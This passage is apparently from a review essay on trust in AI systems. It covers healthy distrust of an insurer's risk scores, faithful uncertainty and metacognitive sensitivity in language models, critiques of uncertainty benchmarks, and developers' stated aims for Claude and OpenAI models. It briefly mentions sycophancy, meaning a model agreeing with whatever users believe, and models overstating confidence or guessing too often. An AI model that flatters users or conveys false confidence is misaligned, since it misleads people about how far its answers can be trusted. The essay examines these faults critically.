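In the other case for distrust, which has little to do with mistakes, Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate each customer's risk of a wide range of illnesses. The insurer then raises premiums or refuses cover for people with high scores. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets all kinds of requirements. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer would probably still distrust it, and that she could be right to.

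A customer may have several reasons to distrust an insurer's risk scores. The insurer earns more if the scores are too high, so it has a motive to overestimate risks, even if it does not do so. The customer also cannot see how the scoring works, and she may think that a machine should never make such an important decision about someone.

An audit could check whether scores are inflated by comparing them with the illnesses people later had, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose the average customer costs the insurer £500 a year, and the system correctly predicts that one customer will cost £1,500. Her premium triples because the prediction is accurate, so she has good reason to oppose the system's use even if she believes every number it produces.

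She also has no decision to make about relying on it. Paaßen and colleagues use Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which comes from one's own decisions, and a danger, which comes from outside. Rain was a danger before umbrellas existed, but once umbrellas became easy to get, people who left home without one were taking a risk. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the system, but for the customer it is a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so on this view it makes no sense to expect people to trust a system that others use to judge them. The same is true of the families that child welfare staff score with the Allegheny tool, where advice about when to accept or check an output is for the staff rather than the families.

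Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a careful or negative attitude toward a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. It is partly rational and partly emotional, and may start as a feeling that something is not right. Because it concerns the use and not the system, the same customer could welcome the scores if her doctor used them to decide which tests to offer her.

A defender of matching can reasonably reply that trust, as Lee and See define it, concerns a person's own goals. The insurer's system does not help the customer achieve hers, so her low trust is accurate. Paaßen and colleagues' conclusion that a system can be trustworthy even when people shouldn't trust it follows only if "trustworthy" means that the system has passed the certifiers' tests. If it means that the system deserves this customer's trust for this use, the system isn't trustworthy.

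I think this answer succeeds, but it requires giving up the idea that trustworthiness is a property of the system alone, because the same software deserves a patient's trust in a doctor's surgery but not in an insurance office. A developer could not establish trustworthiness with any set of tests, and a certificate would be only part of the evidence for it.

Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that distrust may keep people from using systems that would benefit them, and that this worry is greater because their definition includes unease people have not yet reasoned about. They reply that discrimination, data theft and surveillance involving AI have been common enough to justify some delay. That is a fair reason for general caution, but it doesn't show which cases of unease are healthy.

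They offer a more useful test for that. People who distrust one thing always rely on something else, and one can ask whether it is a good basis for their distrust. A doctor may distrust an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with long experience of the disease, while a computer scientist with no medical knowledge may distrust it because of an artefact in the image. Distrust is healthy if it rests on something that bears on what the system does, much as warranted trust does. Many people are likely to fail this test because they have neither the relevant experience nor the time to acquire it. Others have good reasons for distrust but cannot act on them, because their employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. Protective rules and institutions would help them more than a change in attitude.

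### What remains of calibration

Under all of these proposals, a person's trust should respond to at least some of what she learns. Trusting would hardly be a process if nothing could affect it, and watching for errors has little point if finding them makes no difference. The critics reject matching trust to trustworthiness, but to this extent they accept something close to the responsive reading.

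The proposals also improve on a narrow version of matching, in which the only evidence that counts is how often a system has been right. On that version, the insurance customer has no grounds for distrust. Her distrust is a response to evidence if the evidence also includes who runs the system, what they want from it and who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Watchfulness matters too, because people can respond only to what they notice.

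The hiker's case fits less easily, because she would have taken the path without trees even if her trust in the tool had followed the evidence perfectly. People cannot work out which question to ask, or what they should want, from an account of how far to trust an answer. Benk and Sokol are right that good decisions depend on these things, but that is a reason to expect less of calibrated trust rather than to give it up.

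## How an AI system can show when to check its answers

A model can help its user decide whether to check an answer, even if neither of them can identify every error. It produces some answers much more consistently than others, and it can word each answer to reflect that consistency.

### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should reflect how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again, which they call faithful uncertainty. A faithful answer can still be inaccurate, because it only has to match the model's internal state.

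Suppose the railway writer asks when a branch line opened, and the model replies "1868". To measure its consistency, a researcher asks the same question ten more times. Five of the new answers are "1868", one is "the late 1860s" and four are "1871". Only the last four contradict the original reply, so the model's intrinsic confidence in it is 60%:

*intrinsic confidence = 1 − share of sampled answers that contradict the reply*

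The researcher then has a language model estimate, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the date is to be right. If "It opened in 1868" sounds 95% certain, it overstates the answering model's 60% confidence by 35 points, and the reply scores 0.65 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. "It was probably 1868, but I'm not sure" might sound 60% certain and score 1. A reply with several claims scores 1 minus the average gap across them.

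The researcher can do all this without finding out when the line opened, so giving the same answer 60% of the time doesn't necessarily mean the model has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose only 40% of the answers this model repeats six times in ten are correct. The model should then state a probability of 40%, but faithful wording would still sound 60% certain, and the writer would think the date more likely to be right than it is. Correcting for this requires a record of checked answers.

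Confident mistakes also remain. If the model gives 1874 for another line all ten times, the faithful reply is a plain "1874", even if the line opened in 1847. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only giving models more knowledge will remove them. If the writer checks only hedged answers, the wrong date will end up in her report.

Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty achievable because a model's consistency depends only on the model itself, while recognising an error may require information the model lacks. But training a model to hedge faithfully is difficult. An example that teaches it to reply "I'm not sure" becomes wrong once the model has learned the fact in question. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure place, even when its answers are consistent.

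The reason for the uncertainty matters too. A model may alternate between 1868 and 1871 because its training data contained little about the line, or because the line opened to goods trains in one year and to passengers in the other. The writer should look up the date in the first case and specify which opening she means in the second, but she can't tell from "60%" which case she is in.

A model with access to a search engine could do some of the checking itself. Yona and colleagues argue that such a model needs a measure of its own uncertainty even more than a model without search does, because it must decide when to search and how much weight to give a source that contradicts its first answer. They cite research in which search agents without such a measure searched far more than necessary.

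### Hedging every answer

A developer who attaches the same warning to everything, such as "80% confident", avoids these difficulties but doesn't help the writer choose what to check, even if the figure is accurate on average.

Suppose a user has time to check 25 of 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. If all the answers have the same mark, she might as well choose at random, and she will find five errors on average. If the model instead marks half its answers "unsure", and those include 18 of the errors, she will find nine on average by checking 25 of the unsure answers. A new user can still learn from a uniform warning that errors are common, and then check the answers with the highest stakes, but the warning can't help her choose between two answers that matter equally.

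Informative hedges also let a model give answers it would otherwise have to withhold. Suppose it is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, the model can avoid all 40 errors only by withholding all 100 answers. Yona and colleagues would have it give them all with suitable hedges. They define hallucinations as confident errors, so the 40 mistakes would no longer count as hallucinations. This is partly a change of definition, because the user still receives 40 wrong answers and has to do the checking. But a hedged answer, such as a date, at least gives her something to look up.

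A model can score well on the usual measure of faithfulness by hedging every answer equally. To compare models fairly, researchers average faithfulness evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because its wording overstates its confidence by 50 points on average. But a model that always sounded 50% certain would be off by only 25 points on average and would score 0.75, which is higher than leading models typically score, even though its hedges would contain no information about any particular answer.

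### Confidence that is higher when the system is right

Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity." A system has it if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes it from calibration, and researchers often measure it with AUROC.

In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence distinguishes right judgments from wrong ones, is the key to knowing when to trust an AI system. They start from a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast. Partners of similar ability benefited from telling each other how sure they were, but combining judgments did harm when one partner was much better than the other. Later research found that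 pairs gained more when their metacognitive sensitivity was higher, and Lee and colleagues expect the same of people working with AI.

Another proposal is for systems to report their long-run sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so that users know how seriously to take a confidence rating. A system could show this on a scale like a thermometer, or users could spend five to ten minutes comparing a system whose confidence is informative with one whose confidence is not. This might have helped the people who followed nearly worthless confidence labels on logic puzzles. It would add little if the ratings were already well calibrated, because an answer marked 96% would have a 96% chance of being right however the system marked its other answers. Reporting sensitivity is more useful when the labels are vague, such as "high", or when users don't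 know whether to believe the numbers.

Lee and colleagues offer a proposal without new data, and they list several questions researchers still have to test. One is whether reporting sensitivity helps people more than reporting accuracy alone. Another is who should report it, since a system may be biased about its own confidence and an outside monitor might be more reliable. The standard measures also suit choices between a few options better than continuous decisions, such as how high and how fast to fly a drone.

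Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether more sensitive confidence improves decisions. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. After each first answer, people saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated assistants for 100 rounds:

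| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among assistants that were 66% accurate, better confidence signals led to better final answers. The least accurate assistant also helped people as much as the best of the others, because people could follow it when it was confident and otherwise keep their own answers. Someone who is right 57% of the time would be right about 81% of the time (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57) if she did this perfectly and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

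The largest gains came from signals much better than those of real language models. When the AI's confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, which is more typical of such models, people did only two points better than when it contained no information. With 21 to 23 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The participants also got feedback after every round, which taught them how informative the AI's confidence was, and most users of AI models get much less feedback than that.

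Li and Steyvers point out that sensitivity makes no difference to someone who can only guess, because she should follow the AI whatever its confidence. The railway writer is almost in this position when she asks about an obscure line, but she can look up the date, so the AI's confidence still helps her decide when to check.

### How researchers test uncertainty methods

Experiments like this are rare in research on language models. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) examined 40 methods for estimating or expressing a language model's uncertainty, all intended to help users make decisions. They argue that researchers have mostly tested these methods in ways that cannot show whether the methods help.

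Their first criticism concerns the tasks. They looked at the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used:

- 17 tested question answering or common-sense reasoning, although a study of real conversations found that only 6.3% of requests were factual questions.
- 15 were multiple-choice or had a fixed set of answers.
- Six had a meaningful connection to a real task for which someone might use a language model.
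- Two met that condition and also had realistic inputs and questions that people find hard.
- None involved decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

The second criticism is that the tests cover only some kinds of uncertainty. A patient with flu and a patient with an allergy can have identical symptoms, so even a perfect model could not tell from the symptoms which patient has which illness. Only one of the 22 benchmarks deliberately included questions without a single right answer. Many methods also have settings that researchers adjust using sample data, and those settings may work badly on different data. The review covers 19 such methods, and researchers had tested only ten of them on data unlike the sample.

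The third criticism is that researchers try to improve measures such as calibration without checking whether users benefit. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. They also cite theoretical work showing that the value of an AI's confidence depends on how it relates to the user's own confidence. *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people playing an online card game. According to Devic and colleagues, people did better with the AI's help when its confidence aligned more closely with theirs.

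Devic and colleagues therefore call for studies that compare people who see a model's advice and its uncertainty with people who see only the advice and people who get no advice. They cite the history of explainable AI as a reason not to put off such studies, even if benchmarks are quick and cheap. Researchers in that field concentrated on technical problems before experiments showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse.

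The review by Devic and colleagues shows that evidence of usefulness is missing, but the methods may still be useful. The review excludes trivia questions as unrealistic because the only people likely to ask them are contestants, who aren't allowed to use a model. But the railway writer's questions about opening dates are very similar, so the criticism of the benchmarks matters less for that kind of user. It matters more for people who want advice, a summary or computer code.

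### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidance includes some of the same aims. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* introduced a document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave, which it also uses to train them. In that document, *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, which is a calibration aim. They add that it should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which is close to faithful uncertainty. They also count unnecessary caveats as a fault, so a model that hedged everything would not meet their standard.

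The document accepts that people will depend on Claude. It considers this reliance acceptable if "a person would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone trying to improve their programming may be worse off if Claude does all the work. Askell and Carlsmith compare relying on Claude to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which can be sensible even for people who can't easily verify what they learn. They want trust in AI to be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted", which is very close to the responsive reading of calibrated trust.

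OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, including "Express uncertainty" and "Don't be sycophantic". Sycophancy also affects trust, because a model that agrees with whatever its users believe will seem more reliable to them than it is.

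These are statements of what the companies want, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. OpenAI has published some measurements. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec, with another model as the grader. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per part, so the overall rate is weak evidence about how well a model expresses uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

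More direct evidence is less favorable. The faithfulness scores of 0.5 to 0.7 suggest that leading models' wording only weakly reflects how consistent their answers are. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also guessed too often on SimpleQA when errors carried a penalty. Both models predate the constitution, so we can't tell from their results whether it has helped.

Companies may also hesitate to make their models hedge more, because users may prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues argue that hedging need not disrupt an answer if the model hedges only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code.

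### Whether honest signals invite overtrust

When a model hedges some answers, people may find its other answers more persuasive. A writer who sees it hedge one date may decide it is honest and stop checking the dates it gives without a hedge, some of which will be wrong. Lee and colleagues cite research in which confidence ratings changed people's trust in an AI even though its accuracy stayed the same.

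Checking less is not always overtrust, however. Suppose 30 of the model's answers are important enough that the writer checks them all, and she finds the six that are wrong. A new version of the model gives the same answers but hedges 15 of them, including four of the wrong ones. If she now checks only the hedged answers, she saves two and a half hours but misses two errors.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how much time an error would take up. Two of the 15 unhedged answers, about 13%, are wrong, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile if an error would take up more than 75 minutes of her time. Before the model hedged, when she knew only that 20% of the answers were wrong, the threshold was 50 minutes. She can therefore stop checking unhedged answers where an error would take between 50 and 75 minutes. If she also stops checking those where it would take longer, she trusts the unhedged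 answers too much because of the hedges.

Li and Steyvers' results are mildly reassuring, since better signals improved people's final accuracy. But their best assistants made almost no confident mistakes, so people had little chance to be misled. An experiment that could settle the matter would use signals as imperfect as those of real models and let people spend time or money to look answers up. One group would get a model's answers in plain wording, a second the same answers with a uniform warning, a third the same answers with faithful hedges, and a fourth no AI help. The experiment should also last for weeks, because people may need that long to decide that they can trust a model's hedges.

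Researchers would then count how often people accepted confident mistakes without checking, and add up the losses from errors and from time spent checking. The objection would be right if people given answers with faithful hedges accepted more of these mistakes and had higher total losses than people given plain answers. If they accepted more of these mistakes but lost less overall, the hedges would still have been worth having.

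Halfway through the study, the researchers could also make the hedges less informative without telling participants. Participants who were responding to the evidence would start checking unhedged answers again once they found errors among them. Those who carried on as before would be relying on the model's earlier record rather than on how useful its hedges were now.
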